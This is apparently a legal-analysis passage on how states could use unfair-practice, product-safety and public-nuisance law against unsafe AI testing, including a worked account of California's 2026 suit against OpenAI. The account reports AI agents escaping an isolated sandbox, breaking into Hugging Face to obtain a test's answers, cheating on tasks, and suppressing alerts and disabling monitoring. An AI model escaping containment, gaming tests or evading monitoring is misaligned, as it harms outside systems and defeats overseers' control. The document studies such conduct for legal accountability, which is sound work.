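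A court has good reasons to distrust these numbers. If the chance of the disaster is one in ten million instead of one in a million, the expected loss falls to $500,000 a year and no longer justifies the containment. Nobody can use a few thousand tests to tell which of these two chances is right. Even the ordinary breakout rate is hard to measure. If Larkfield had run 500 tests without a breakout, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, at 95 percent confidence. Larkfield would need about 9,000 clean tests to show that the rate was below 1 in 3,000, and by then it would be testing different models.

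The tests are not independent either, because one flaw in a sandbox can let many agents escape at once. The size of the loss is also open to argument, and each side can hire an expert who chooses favorable figures.

The same difficulty affects the real case. OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control can't be converted to a rate without the total number of tests. About one test in 100 went wrong if there were 8,000 tests, but about one in 100,000 if there were 8 million.

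A state can rely less on estimates by identifying cheap precautions the company skipped. If Larkfield could have closed the hole in its sandbox for $10,000 a year, with the same reduction in breakouts, the repair would be worthwhile at any chance above about 1 in 900,000 per test, so the judge would not need to choose between the experts. The state can also show that the harm was likely by pointing to earlier escapes, ignored alerts and written warnings from staff, which would be more persuasive than a calculated probability.

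### Poor data security as a precedent

States already penalize companies for inadequate data security without waiting for thieves to misuse the data. In *Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could treat poor data security as an unfair practice, and state attorneys general have brought many similar cases.

In November 2025, for example, California, New York and Connecticut settled with Illuminate Education, a school software company, over a breach that had exposed information about millions of students. The states alleged that Illuminate had left former employees' logins active, failed to watch for suspicious activity and failed to keep backup databases separate from live ones. Illuminate agreed to pay $5.1 million and fix these problems. The states did not have to find a student who had suffered identity theft. Their complaints about monitoring and separation would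 apply to an AI sandbox with little change.

The Illuminate case began after a breach, but in 2018 New York acted without waiting for one. The attorney general's staff tested dozens of phone apps for a known security flaw. Apps from Western Union, Priceline, Equifax and two other companies failed to check properly that they were connected to the right server, so an eavesdropper on the same wireless network could have read what users typed. All five companies agreed to run better security programs. New York could not then sue over unfairness alone, so it based its claims on the companies' assurances that they protected users' information. But its method of looking for weaknesses before thieves find them is close to what enforcing AI testing duties before harm would require.

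This approach would be harder to copy for AI testing, because it relied on products anyone could get, such as the apps and the recalled toys. Data security also has a clearer legal basis than AI testing. The California Attorney General's complaint over the 2023 breach at the genetic-testing company 23andMe, *People v. Chrome Holding Co. et al*, cites three privacy statutes that require reasonable security for personal information. No California statute sets a similar requirement for containing an AI model. Security experts have also had decades to agree on basic measures, such as cancelling old passwords, which makes it easier to say that a company fell short.

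### Borrowing other laws in California

Under the UCL's "unlawful" branch, the state can avoid most of the argument about likelihood by showing that a business practice violated some other law. The UCL then supplies its own remedies, including an injunction. The other law can be a criminal statute or a regulation, and it need not give the plaintiff a right to sue.

If a large developer skips a test promised in its safety framework, the attorney general could try to sue under the UCL over that breach of SB 53 and ask a judge to order the test. The order would matter much more than the extra UCL penalty, which is far smaller than the penalty under SB 53 itself.

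The company would answer that the legislature meant the remedy it chose to be the only one. A comparison with AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, supports this argument a little. AB 2013 has no enforcement clause, so the state would probably have to use the UCL, as *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains. SB 53 has an enforcement clause, so a court could infer that the legislature saw no need for the UCL.

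But the attorney general has the better argument. The UCL's remedies add to those under other laws unless a statute expressly provides otherwise. SB 53 specifies who can sue for its penalty, but it does not call that penalty the only remedy, and it preserves remedies under existing law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to sue under the UCL for violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under the banking law itself. In *Loeffler v. Target* (2014), the court blocked a consumer claim over sales tax, but only because the tax code had its own detailed procedure for settling such disputes, and SB 53 has none as complete.

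Two other uses of SB 53 are more doubtful. A district attorney who used the UCL to sue over a violation of SB 53 would be enforcing a law whose penalties the legislature reserved for the attorney general. If the attorney general used the UCL to penalize a smaller frontier developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk, the company could object that the legislature deliberately left smaller developers out of the penalty clause.

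*Computer-intrusion law.* California's Penal Code section 502 makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without permission, or to cause such access. California alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without authorization, according to International Business Times UK. Proving knowledge would be difficult because OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only afterwards. If that is true, the state would have to show that someone at the company knew enough from earlier escapes, or persuade a court to attribute the agents' actions to OpenAI. Courts have little experience with the second argument, since an AI agent is neither an employee nor an ordinary tool.

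The state could instead rely on trespass to chattels, the civil wrong of interfering with someone's property, which can include a computer. But in *Pneuma International, Inc. v. Cho*, a dispute over an internet domain, a California appeals court held that proving such a trespass in a business setting does not by itself prove an unlawful practice under the UCL. The plaintiff had also sued under section 502 and lost that claim. A state would therefore be safer proving that a statute was breached.

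A company does not automatically break the law by breaking its own policy. SB 53 changes this for a large developer's published framework, but not for every internal document. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but an unpublished rule about sandboxes might not be part of the framework.

Such a rule is still useful evidence of unfairness. If OpenAI's engineers wrote that every test must have live monitoring, the company can hardly argue later that it was unknown or impossible. But a court should ask whether the precaution was reasonable, so that a company gains nothing by leaving its rules unwritten.

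### People who are not customers

The people most endangered by a sandbox that an AI agent can escape may never have used the developer's products, so consumer protection law may not seem to cover them. OpenAI could argue that its relationship with Hugging Face, or with a hospital that an escaped agent might attack, is not a consumer matter.

Courts have rejected similar arguments. LabMD's patients had not chosen the laboratory, since their doctors sent it their samples, and many did not know it held their records. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website printed checks without properly confirming that the user owned the bank account, and fraudsters used it to draw money from strangers' accounts. A federal appeals court found the website's practice unfair even though the strangers had never dealt with it. Strangers to a business are also less able to avoid the injury, which makes that part of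 the federal formula easier to meet. The California Department of Justice makes the related argument in its complaint that the public should not "bear the cost" of protecting itself from AI companies' experiments.

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is broad enough to cover AI safety testing. In *Barquis v. Merchants Collection Association* (1972), the state supreme court applied the UCL's predecessor to a debt collector that sued debtors in the wrong counties to make the suits harder to defend, even though the debtors were not its customers. Testing a model that a company plans to sell, or to use in building its next model, is plainly part of the company's business.

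The objection is stronger in states whose statutes cover only conduct connected with a sale or advertisement. It is also stronger where the likely victim is a large company, because a bank, for example, has security staff and can avoid some attacks that a patient cannot. In such a case, the state should explain how the harm would reach ordinary people, for instance through customers who lose access to their accounts.

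### The benefits of the test

A safety test benefits the public because it can reveal a dangerous ability before a company releases a model. The federal formula and California's balancing test both require a court to weigh such benefits. If a state penalized a developer for risky testing, the developer could fairly complain that the state was ignoring the test's purpose.

The answer depends on what the court compares. If Larkfield could have learned the same thing in a secure sandbox, the only benefit of using an insecure one is what the company saved by skipping the precaution. Those savings count in its favor only to the extent that they benefited consumers or competition, perhaps through lower prices. California seems to have worded its nuisance claim with this in mind. According to International Business Times UK, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of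 *unsafe* testing, so it does not have to attack testing in general.

But a tighter sandbox can make a test less informative. A model that cannot reach the internet may fail at tasks it could do with a connection, so testers may underestimate it. Suppose tighter containment caused Larkfield to miss dangers that would cost the public $7 million a year after release. With the $3 million for the containment itself, the total cost would be $10 million, more than the $9 million the containment would save at a breakout rate of 1 in 1,000. On those figures, the looser sandbox would not be unfair.

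A company should not win this argument just by asserting that realism requires an open connection. It may be able to give the model a copy of part of the internet, or allow a few connections and have someone watch them. The court should ask which of these alternatives the company considered before the test and why it rejected them. A company that also trains its model during the experiment has a weaker claim to the benefits of safety testing, since part of the work makes the model more capable. To argue this against OpenAI, the state would need records showing the purpose of each run.

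## Acting on the hazard itself through product-safety and nuisance law

An unfairness case is mostly about how a company behaved, but product-safety law lets a regulator act because a product is dangerous, even if its maker was careful and honest. Under nuisance law, a state can ask a court to end a dangerous activity. Product-safety law mostly covers goods on sale, so it applies poorly to a developer's internal tests, but regulators have used it for decades to act before anyone is injured.

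### Reporting and recalling dangerous products

The U.S. Congress's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) is the main law behind the federal toy recalls. Much of it depends on the term "substantial product hazard", which the U.S. Code's *Substantial product hazards* defines as a defect, or a breach of a safety rule, that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. When judging a defect, the CPSC can consider how many defective products are in circulation and how severe the risk is. A defect that rarely causes harm can therefore qualify if it could kill someone.

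A company must tell the CPSC "immediately" once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has such a defect. The CPSC's *How Can My Company Report a Potentially Defective or Hazardous Product?* sets the limit at 24 hours. A company that is unsure can investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, the CPSC presumes the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. The duty applies even if the company has received no report of an injury.

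SB 53's 15-day deadline is much longer, and the act has no presumption of knowledge. Such a presumption would prevent a developer from avoiding the duty to report by failing to look. It would matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had not noticed.

After a hearing, the CPSC can order a company to stop distributing a product, warn the public, and offer a repair, replacement or refund. It can ask a federal court to halt sales while the hearing is pending. Without first holding a hearing, it can sue over an "imminently hazardous" product, one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The court can order a recall or any other relief needed to protect the public. The U.S. Code does not require the CPSC to compare the costs and benefits of that relief before it sues.

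A company that knowingly fails to report a hazard can owe up to $100,000 per violation and $15 million for a related series of violations, before adjustments for inflation. When the CPSC decides how large a penalty to seek, it must consider whether anyone was injured, so a lack of injuries can reduce the penalty but does not excuse the company.

Manufacturers must also send samples of any product covered by a children's safety rule to an accredited outside laboratory for testing before they sell it. For toys, the law specifies who must test, against what standard and by when. Frontier AI statutes have no equivalent requirement for outside testing.

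### What state attorneys general can enforce

Since 2008, 15 U.S.C. 2073 has allowed state attorneys general to enforce parts of the Consumer Product Safety Act in federal court.

| States can sue over | The act leaves to federal officials |
|---|---|
| Selling a product that breaks a safety rule | Failing to report a hazard |
| Selling a recalled product or a banned hazardous substance | Refusing to provide records or allow an inspection |
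| Disobeying an order to warn the public or offer a repair, replacement or refund | Misleading CPSC investigators |
| Lacking a required safety certificate, issuing a false one or skipping a required laboratory test | Putting undue influence on an outside laboratory |
| Misusing a registered safety certification mark | Bringing an imminent-hazard suit |

States can also enforce narrower rules on stockpiling and on cellulose insulation. In each case, it is enough that the violation "affects or may affect" the state or its residents, so the attorney general can enforce the rule even if no one has been injured.

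Under this section, a state can win an injunction but not a penalty. It must generally give the CPSC 30 days' notice before suing, unless the CPSC agrees to an earlier suit or the state decides it must act immediately to protect residents from a substantial product hazard. It usually cannot sue separately over a violation that the federal government is already pursuing in court, unless the violation is selling a recalled or noncompliant product.

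A state could use this power to stop sales of a toy that had not had its required laboratory test, even if the toy was safe. This is the closest existing match for what an attorney general would want to do about an untested AI model. The power works because Congress and the CPSC have specified the test. But states cannot enforce the duty to report a hazard or the ban on pressuring laboratories, and equivalents of these two rules would be among the most useful for AI testing.

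State enforcement can help when the federal agency is weak. Mondaq's *No Quorum No More?* (2026) reports that the CPSC had a single commissioner for about a year, with nearly all its authority delegated to him. The agency regained a quorum on 8 September 2026, according to its announcement, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). But states can't fully replace the CPSC, because most of what they can enforce depends on a federal rule, recall or order.

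Section 2073 also leaves states free to use their own laws. Illinois bans the sale of recalled children's products. Under California's Proposition 65, the attorney general doesn't have to find anyone who became ill before asking a court to stop a business that "threatens to violate" its duty to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm.

Massachusetts went further in the 1990s, when its attorney general used his power to write consumer protection rules to set safety standards for handguns. One standard requires that a gun not fire when dropped a meter onto concrete. Gun makers and dealers challenged the rules, arguing that he could regulate deception but not product safety, and the state's highest court sided with him in 1999. An attorney general with similar power could try to require a safety test for AI models sold in the state. A rule for models that a company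 never sells would be harder to justify, and many attorneys general, including California's under the UCL, have no general power to write consumer protection rules.

### How many failures make a risk unreasonable

Federal vehicle-safety law also uses the idea of an "unreasonable risk". In the 1970s, General Motors (GM) repeatedly refused government orders to warn owners about defects in older vehicles. Three of the resulting cases reached the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

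| Part | Evidence of failure | GM's main defense | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels on pickup trucks (1975) | 160 owners reported 436 failures | Owners had overloaded the trucks | Sent back to the trial court |
| Steering arms on Cadillacs (1977) | GM had sold six times as many replacements as for adjacent model years | Few injuries were likely | Government won |
| Carburetors on Chevrolets and Buicks (1977) | At least 665 engine fires | At most about three more injuries were likely | Government won, but GM could contest the penalty |

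In the wheels case, *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), both sides agreed that a collapsing wheel was dangerous but disagreed about whether the wheels were defective. The D.C. Circuit held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal use, not counting failures from ordinary wear. Normal use includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and GM itself had said that everybody knew people sometimes overloaded trucks. The government did not have to explain why the wheels broke, but GM was entitled to try to prove that owners had abused them in ways it could not have foreseen.

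In a later trial-court ruling, *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that a "significant" number means more than a trivial number and need not be a substantial percentage of the vehicles.

In the Cadillac case, GM conceded the defect but argued that the risk was reasonable. It said the steering arms broke mainly at low speed, and its expert predicted only two injuries, with less than a 1 percent chance of a death, among the roughly 40,000 cars still on the road. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977). Steering arms had failed while people were driving, and a driver whose steering arm fails loses control of the car. The court considered these facts enough to prove an unreasonable risk.

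Judge Harold Leventhal disagreed in part because he thought GM should have a chance to prove at a new trial that the failures were harmless. But he wrote that if the case had arisen when the cars were new, proof of the defect would have justified a warning "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed". He also objected to GM's reliance on a lack of complaints. GM could have collected data on the failures through its dealers, so he thought it should bear the burden of doing so.

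In the carburetor case, a badly fitted plug could fall out and spill gasoline onto the engine. GM argued that most of the fires had already happened and that the number still to come would be "negligible". The D.C. Circuit held in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) that the law's purpose was to "prevent serious injuries stemming from established defects before they occur". The court also noted that regulators had held back about seven years earlier because GM predicted that failures would decline, a prediction that proved badly wrong.

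This reasoning would help a state that can't calculate a failure rate, since OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control are hard to call trivial. Leventhal's point about data applies even more strongly to AI because a developer controls both the test and the logs. If the developer didn't monitor its agents, the lack of known damage is weak evidence that they caused none.

Parts had already failed in all three cases, though the courts didn't require many injuries. If a state sued over a sandbox with an open connection that no model had used, it would need other evidence that an escape was likely.

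The danger was also easier to see in these cases. A car that loses its steering can crash, but an AI agent that leaves its sandbox may only download a public file, so the state would need to show what the escaped agents tried to do and what they could do. The orders at issue only required GM to send letters to owners, and the court accepted that cost matters in deciding what is reasonable. It might have demanded more evidence before ordering GM to stop making cars.

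### Cruise and the power of a permit

California already licenses one kind of AI testing. A company needs a permit from the DMV to test driverless cars on public roads, and another to deploy them for the public. In October 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by GM, held both permits.

On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and she fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, traveling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour.

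Cruise met with officials the next day and showed them a video. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), the video ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the whole video but had connection problems, and that they had not told the officials about the dragging.

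On 24 October, the DMV suspended both driverless permits. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four grounds:

- the vehicles were not safe for the public's operation;
- Cruise had misrepresented safety information;
- an act or omission by Cruise made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public;
- public safety required an immediate suspension.

The DMV treated Cruise's omissions as a danger in themselves because they made it harder for officials to judge whether the cars were safe. A regulator of AI testing could reason the same way about a developer that hid the logs of a model's escape.

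The suspension followed a serious injury, so most of the case falls outside pre-harm enforcement. The suspension of the testing permit is an exception. The car in the accident was operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV suspended the testing permit too, without waiting for a test car to hurt someone. It did so because the test cars might react to a pedestrian in the same way.

The suspension took effect immediately and would remain in force while Cruise waited for any hearing it demanded. To get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. CBS News reported that Cruise soon paused its San Francisco operations. It could still test cars with a human safety driver because the DMV did not suspend that permit. An equivalent order for an AI developer might stop unmonitored tests but allow those with stronger isolation and a person ready to shut them down.

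The DMV spent years contesting Tesla's marketing, but it stopped Cruise only 22 days after the accident. It could act this quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires permission to test an AI model, and as of December 2026 no state appears to license frontier AI testing. An attorney general who discovers an insecure sandbox therefore has to persuade a judge to stop the test, and the developer can continue in the meantime.

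Licensing does not guarantee safety, however. The DMV had approved Cruise's cars before the accident. An agency that licensed AI tests would also need engineers able to evaluate a sandbox, and slow approvals could delay the tests that reveal dangerous abilities.

### Is an AI model a product?

The Consumer Product Safety Act covers an "article" that a company makes or distributes for consumers to use. A talking toy is an article, so the CPSC could act if the toy's software made the battery overheat. A model that people use through a website is much harder to fit into this definition. The act defines a "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. An attack on a hospital could create such a risk, but data theft alone would not.

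The act is even harder to apply to an unreleased model, because most of it concerns products that companies sell or distribute. A company can violate the act before selling a product, by manufacturing it for sale, but only if the product breaks a safety rule or is already subject to a recall, order or ban. The CPSC has no safety rule for frontier AI models.

Courts have been more flexible in lawsuits over injuries. They traditionally limited product liability to physical goods, partly so that it would not cover the ideas in books. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so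 no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The judge's distinction would help a state in a case about AI agents. Breaking into a server is something the system does, so a developer could hardly describe it as an idea. The ruling also suggests that a court can treat software as a product even when it is offered as an online service, though this was an early ruling by one trial judge.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and allow the federal government, states and injured people to sue. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. A company whose AI agent breaks into a computer system, for example, could not use that defense. AB 316 doesn't classify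 AI as a product, and it applies only where the plaintiff alleges that the AI caused harm.

Even if courts accept that a model is a product, product liability law does little for a state before an injury, because it exists mainly to compensate people who have been hurt. A model that a company uses only internally also has no buyers, but a nuisance claim doesn't require a sale.

### What makes a public nuisance

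California defines nuisance very broadly. Section 3479 of its Civil Code covers anything that is harmful to health, or that obstructs the free use of property in a way that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or neighborhood, or a considerable number of people, at the same time, even if it affects them unequally. Section 3494 allows an authorized public body or officer to abate, or end, a public nuisance.

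The California Supreme Court has added that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. It is substantial if it would seriously bother an ordinary person, and unreasonable if the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. The state must also show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial cause of the problem.

The state can bring a nuisance claim without showing a false statement or a breach of another statute. A developer might cite section 3482, which protects anything done under a statute's express authority. SB 53 would not help the developer much, because it does not expressly authorize anyone to run a test in an insecure sandbox.

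The number of people affected is a bigger problem, because an agent's break-in to one company's servers may look like a private wrong. The state can answer that many people depend on those servers, or that the same testing practice endangers many other systems. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI cites potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users, according to International Business Times UK.

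### When a threat is enough

Storing explosives in the middle of a city is a traditional example of a public nuisance. The neighbors don't have to wait for an explosion, because the danger already affects how safely they can live. Courts can also stop an activity that has not yet become a nuisance, but they want strong evidence that it will become one.

*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) shows how strong the evidence of future harm must be for a court to act before the harm occurs. SCA was burying toxic waste above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois. Experts testified that the ground could sink and let chemicals escape, and that some of the chemicals could react and explode. The company replied that any harm was speculative, and it had permits from the state environmental agency. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste because it found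 that serious harm was highly probable.

One judge, Howard Ryan, agreed with the result but thought courts should require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is greater. The FTC's commissioners applied similar reasoning to LabMD's data security. A state worried about a rare AI disaster could seldom show that the disaster was highly probable, so it would want a court to follow Ryan.

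The state can reduce this problem by defining the nuisance as repeated intrusions into other people's computers. It then needs to predict only another intrusion. After 80 losses of control, another may well be highly probable if the developer has changed nothing, even though an attack on a power grid is not. The state can still use the possibility of a disaster to argue that the intrusions are unreasonable.

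Fear of a hazard won't support a nuisance claim without good evidence. In 1996 the California Supreme Court rejected a family's private nuisance claim over electromagnetic fields from power lines beside their home, partly because the state's utility regulator had found too little evidence that the fields were dangerous. A developer could cite this case against a claim based on general forecasts about AI, but it would be less useful against a claim based on logs of actual escapes.

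### Selling a product and running a dangerous activity

The main dispute over public nuisance concerns lawful products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), ten California cities and counties sued ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams over old lead paint in homes. The paint had been legal when the companies or their predecessors sold it, but a state appeals court held them liable for promoting it for use inside homes while knowing that it could poison children, not merely for making or selling it.

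The evidence of that promotion ran only to 1950, so the court limited the order to homes built before 1951. This reduced the fund the companies had to pay into from $1.15 billion to about $409 million, and they settled in 2019 for $305 million. The fund was for finding and removing lead hazards, not for compensating injured children. The court treated it as a way to end a danger of future harm, so the state did not have to show that a child had been poisoned in each house.

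The Oklahoma Supreme Court read nuisance law much more narrowly. The state had won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson by arguing that the company's misleading marketing of opioid painkillers had helped cause an epidemic of addiction. In 2021 the court overturned the award, holding that the state's nuisance law does not extend to making, marketing and selling lawful products. It reasoned that the injuries were to individuals and not to a right that the public shares. It also noted that a manufacturer does not control its product after the sale, and it feared that companies could remain liable forever.

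If a developer released a model and a customer used it to attack a bank, an Oklahoma court would probably treat the state's suit against the developer as a claim about a lawful product and reject it. A California court would probably ask whether the developer had promoted the model for a use it knew to be dangerous. The state would also have to connect that promotion to the attack. California prosecutors lost their opioid case against Johnson & Johnson and other drug companies in 2021 because they had not shown that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions.

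An unsafe test is more like the explosives and the waste site. The developer runs the test, controls the sandbox and can stop at any time. No customer's choice comes between the developer's conduct and the harm, and its liability for running the test can end once it makes the test safe. Two of Oklahoma's objections, about control and endless liability, are therefore much weaker here.

*ConAgra* helps the state but leaves open whether it must prove that an AI company knew of the hazard. The court required proof that the paint companies actually knew of the danger, which separated wrongful promotion from ordinary selling. A company that creates a hazard on its own computers may not deserve the same protection, but a cautious attorney general would still try to prove knowledge.

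The Oklahoma decision could be an obstacle even in a case about testing. The court said that the state's nuisance law had traditionally covered crimes that amount to a nuisance, physical injury to property, and offensive activity that makes property uninhabitable. An intrusion into a distant server does not closely resemble any of these, unless the state can prove that the company committed a computer crime. California's statute has no such limit, so an attorney general there has a better chance of succeeding than one in Oklahoma.

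The Oklahoma court also thought that legislatures, not judges, should decide how to regulate a complex social problem. That objection also applies to AI testing. A judge who decided how well a developer must isolate every experiment would be setting a standard that California's legislature chose not to set. The objection is weaker when the state asks the judge to order a developer to fix a specific flaw that has already let agents escape.

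## A worked case: California against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, and no judge has yet ruled on whether the company broke the law. Most of what is known about the case is either an allegation, which California must prove, or an admission by OpenAI, which California can use as evidence. OpenAI can admit that its agents broke into Hugging Face and still deny liability by arguing that its testing was neither unfair nor a public nuisance.

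### The break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, according to CBS News. Agents running on these models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July.

The opening pages of the California Department of Justice's complaint refer to "hundreds" of agents. International Business Times UK gives the state's figure as about 700. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reported in August that about 1,200 agents were communicating with each other and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The state's figure may come from METR, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

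The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa*. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Either aim helps California argue that the attack was foreseeable, because the state alleges that OpenAI's models were already known to "cheat on tasks". A company that knows its model cheats should expect it to look for answers outside the test, but it is less obvious that the company should expect it to break into another business to find them.

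| Claim | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face | Admitted | Associated Press |
| OpenAI did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important | Admitted | NPR |
| Agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | Reported by OpenAI in early October, according to the state | Associated Press |
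| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI told it so | California Department of Justice |
| OpenAI made only 27 of those incidents public | Alleged | TecnoAndroid |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes | Alleged | California Department of Justice |

The figure of 80 is higher than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found, according to NPR. Its meaning depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, which could include acts as different as an agent opening a website it was told to avoid and an agent stealing a password. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest that the others were similar.

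### The investigation and the subpoena

Bonta had opened an investigation by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Fifteen other attorneys general had demanded answers from OpenAI a month earlier, according to the Iowa Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

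Bonta already had a connection to OpenAI's safety practices through the agreement he reached with the company when it restructured in 2025. Shopifreaks quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The caption of his lawsuit cites two state statutes but not the 2025 agreement.

The Los Angeles Times dates the subpoena to September and International Business Times UK to October. The complaint refers to "subpoenas", so there may have been more than one. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said at the time that the company would provide information about the incident and its response.

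California alleges that OpenAI instead sent public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. These described selected incidents only in general terms. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of withholding details about "the full universe of incidents". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

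The two accounts partly overlap, since the state says it learned of more than 80 incidents from OpenAI. Seven weeks is a short time for a large company to produce documents that may contain trade secrets and unfixed security flaws. The charge of stonewalling would look weaker if OpenAI asked for more time or a confidentiality agreement, but fair if it just sent old blog posts and stopped answering. The letters between the two sides would show which happened.

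OpenAI supplied the most damaging number in the complaint. Other developers will notice, and their lawyers could conclude that it is safer to give the state nothing. Bonta could discourage this by seeking a smaller penalty when a company discloses fully.

### The defendants and the relief sought

The state is suing the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, as California plaintiffs commonly do so that they can add people or companies later.

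In its introduction, the state calls both named defendants "OpenAI" and does not separate their conduct. It will eventually have to, because a California appeals court held in *Emery v. Visa* (2002) that a defendant is liable under the UCL only if it took part in the practice or controlled it. The business ran the tests, so to hold the Foundation liable, the state could try to show that the Foundation's safety committee knew about the weak monitoring and let the tests continue.

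Like Florida in its suit over ChatGPT, California makes its allegations "on information and belief". This is easier to justify here because OpenAI holds the logs and staff messages that would prove the claims.

California wants an injunction that would require OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget. It also wants the company to return money or property obtained through unfair competition and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. NPR reports that the state is asking for damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief, and the UCL does not provide for damages.

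The state is also asking for disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. A private plaintiff generally can't get this under the UCL, but the legislature has allowed the attorney general to seek it. The amount would be hard to calculate because OpenAI had not sold the unreleased model it was testing. The state might argue that the company profited by developing models faster, or by spending less on monitoring.

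Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have answered the complaint, moved to dismiss it or removed the case to federal court. A defendant normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, so OpenAI's deadline would be mid-December at the earliest, and the parties can agree to extend it.

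OpenAI could begin with a demurrer, in which a defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every factual allegation were true. Gaps in the state's evidence would matter little at that stage but much more at trial.

### What California has to prove

| Claim | What the state must prove | Evidence it cites | What it will still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, fraudulent practice | OpenAI's statements about testing were likely to deceive the public | Assurances of strict control and constant oversight, followed by escapes | The exact wording and date of each statement, and records of the tests at that time |
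| UCL, unfair practice | The testing caused or threatened harm that outweighed its usefulness | Missing safeguards, weak monitoring and repeated losses of control | The purpose of each test and the cost of making it safer |
| UCL, unlawful practice | OpenAI broke another law | Agents' unauthorized access to outside systems | Proof of any knowledge or intent the other law requires |
| Public nuisance | The testing substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the public | The Hugging Face attack, similar incidents and the threat to other systems | Evidence that the danger reached a considerable number of people and continues |

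The claim about misleading statements looks strongest. According to the California Department of Justice, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight. Constant oversight is a factual claim that a judge can check against monitoring logs, and OpenAI has already admitted gaps in its monitoring. But the introduction to the complaint paraphrases these assurances, and much will depend on the company's exact words. If OpenAI wrote that it "aims to" monitor every test, the state would have a harder case.

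The allegation that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents is weaker on its own. California courts generally treat silence as deceptive only when the company had a duty to speak or when the missing fact contradicted something it had said. The state would have to connect the other incidents to a specific assurance. It would also need to know when OpenAI discovered each one, because a company can't disclose an escape it hasn't noticed. But if a company had promised constant oversight, its failure to notice dozens of escapes could itself be evidence that the promise was misleading.

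The state bases its unfairness claim partly on what happened before the July attack. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. If someone saw those signs and let the test go on, the state can argue that OpenAI knowingly took the risk. If nobody saw them, the state can still argue that the monitoring was inadequate, but it will find it harder to prove that the company acted "knowingly", as Bonta says it did.

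The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, but does not name them in that passage. The most important would be the Preparedness Framework. If the framework called for the monitoring that OpenAI has admitted it did not do, the state could use that omission to show that OpenAI had made a false public promise and had known the precaution was needed. The state could also try to show a breach of SB 53.

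### The evidence for a public nuisance

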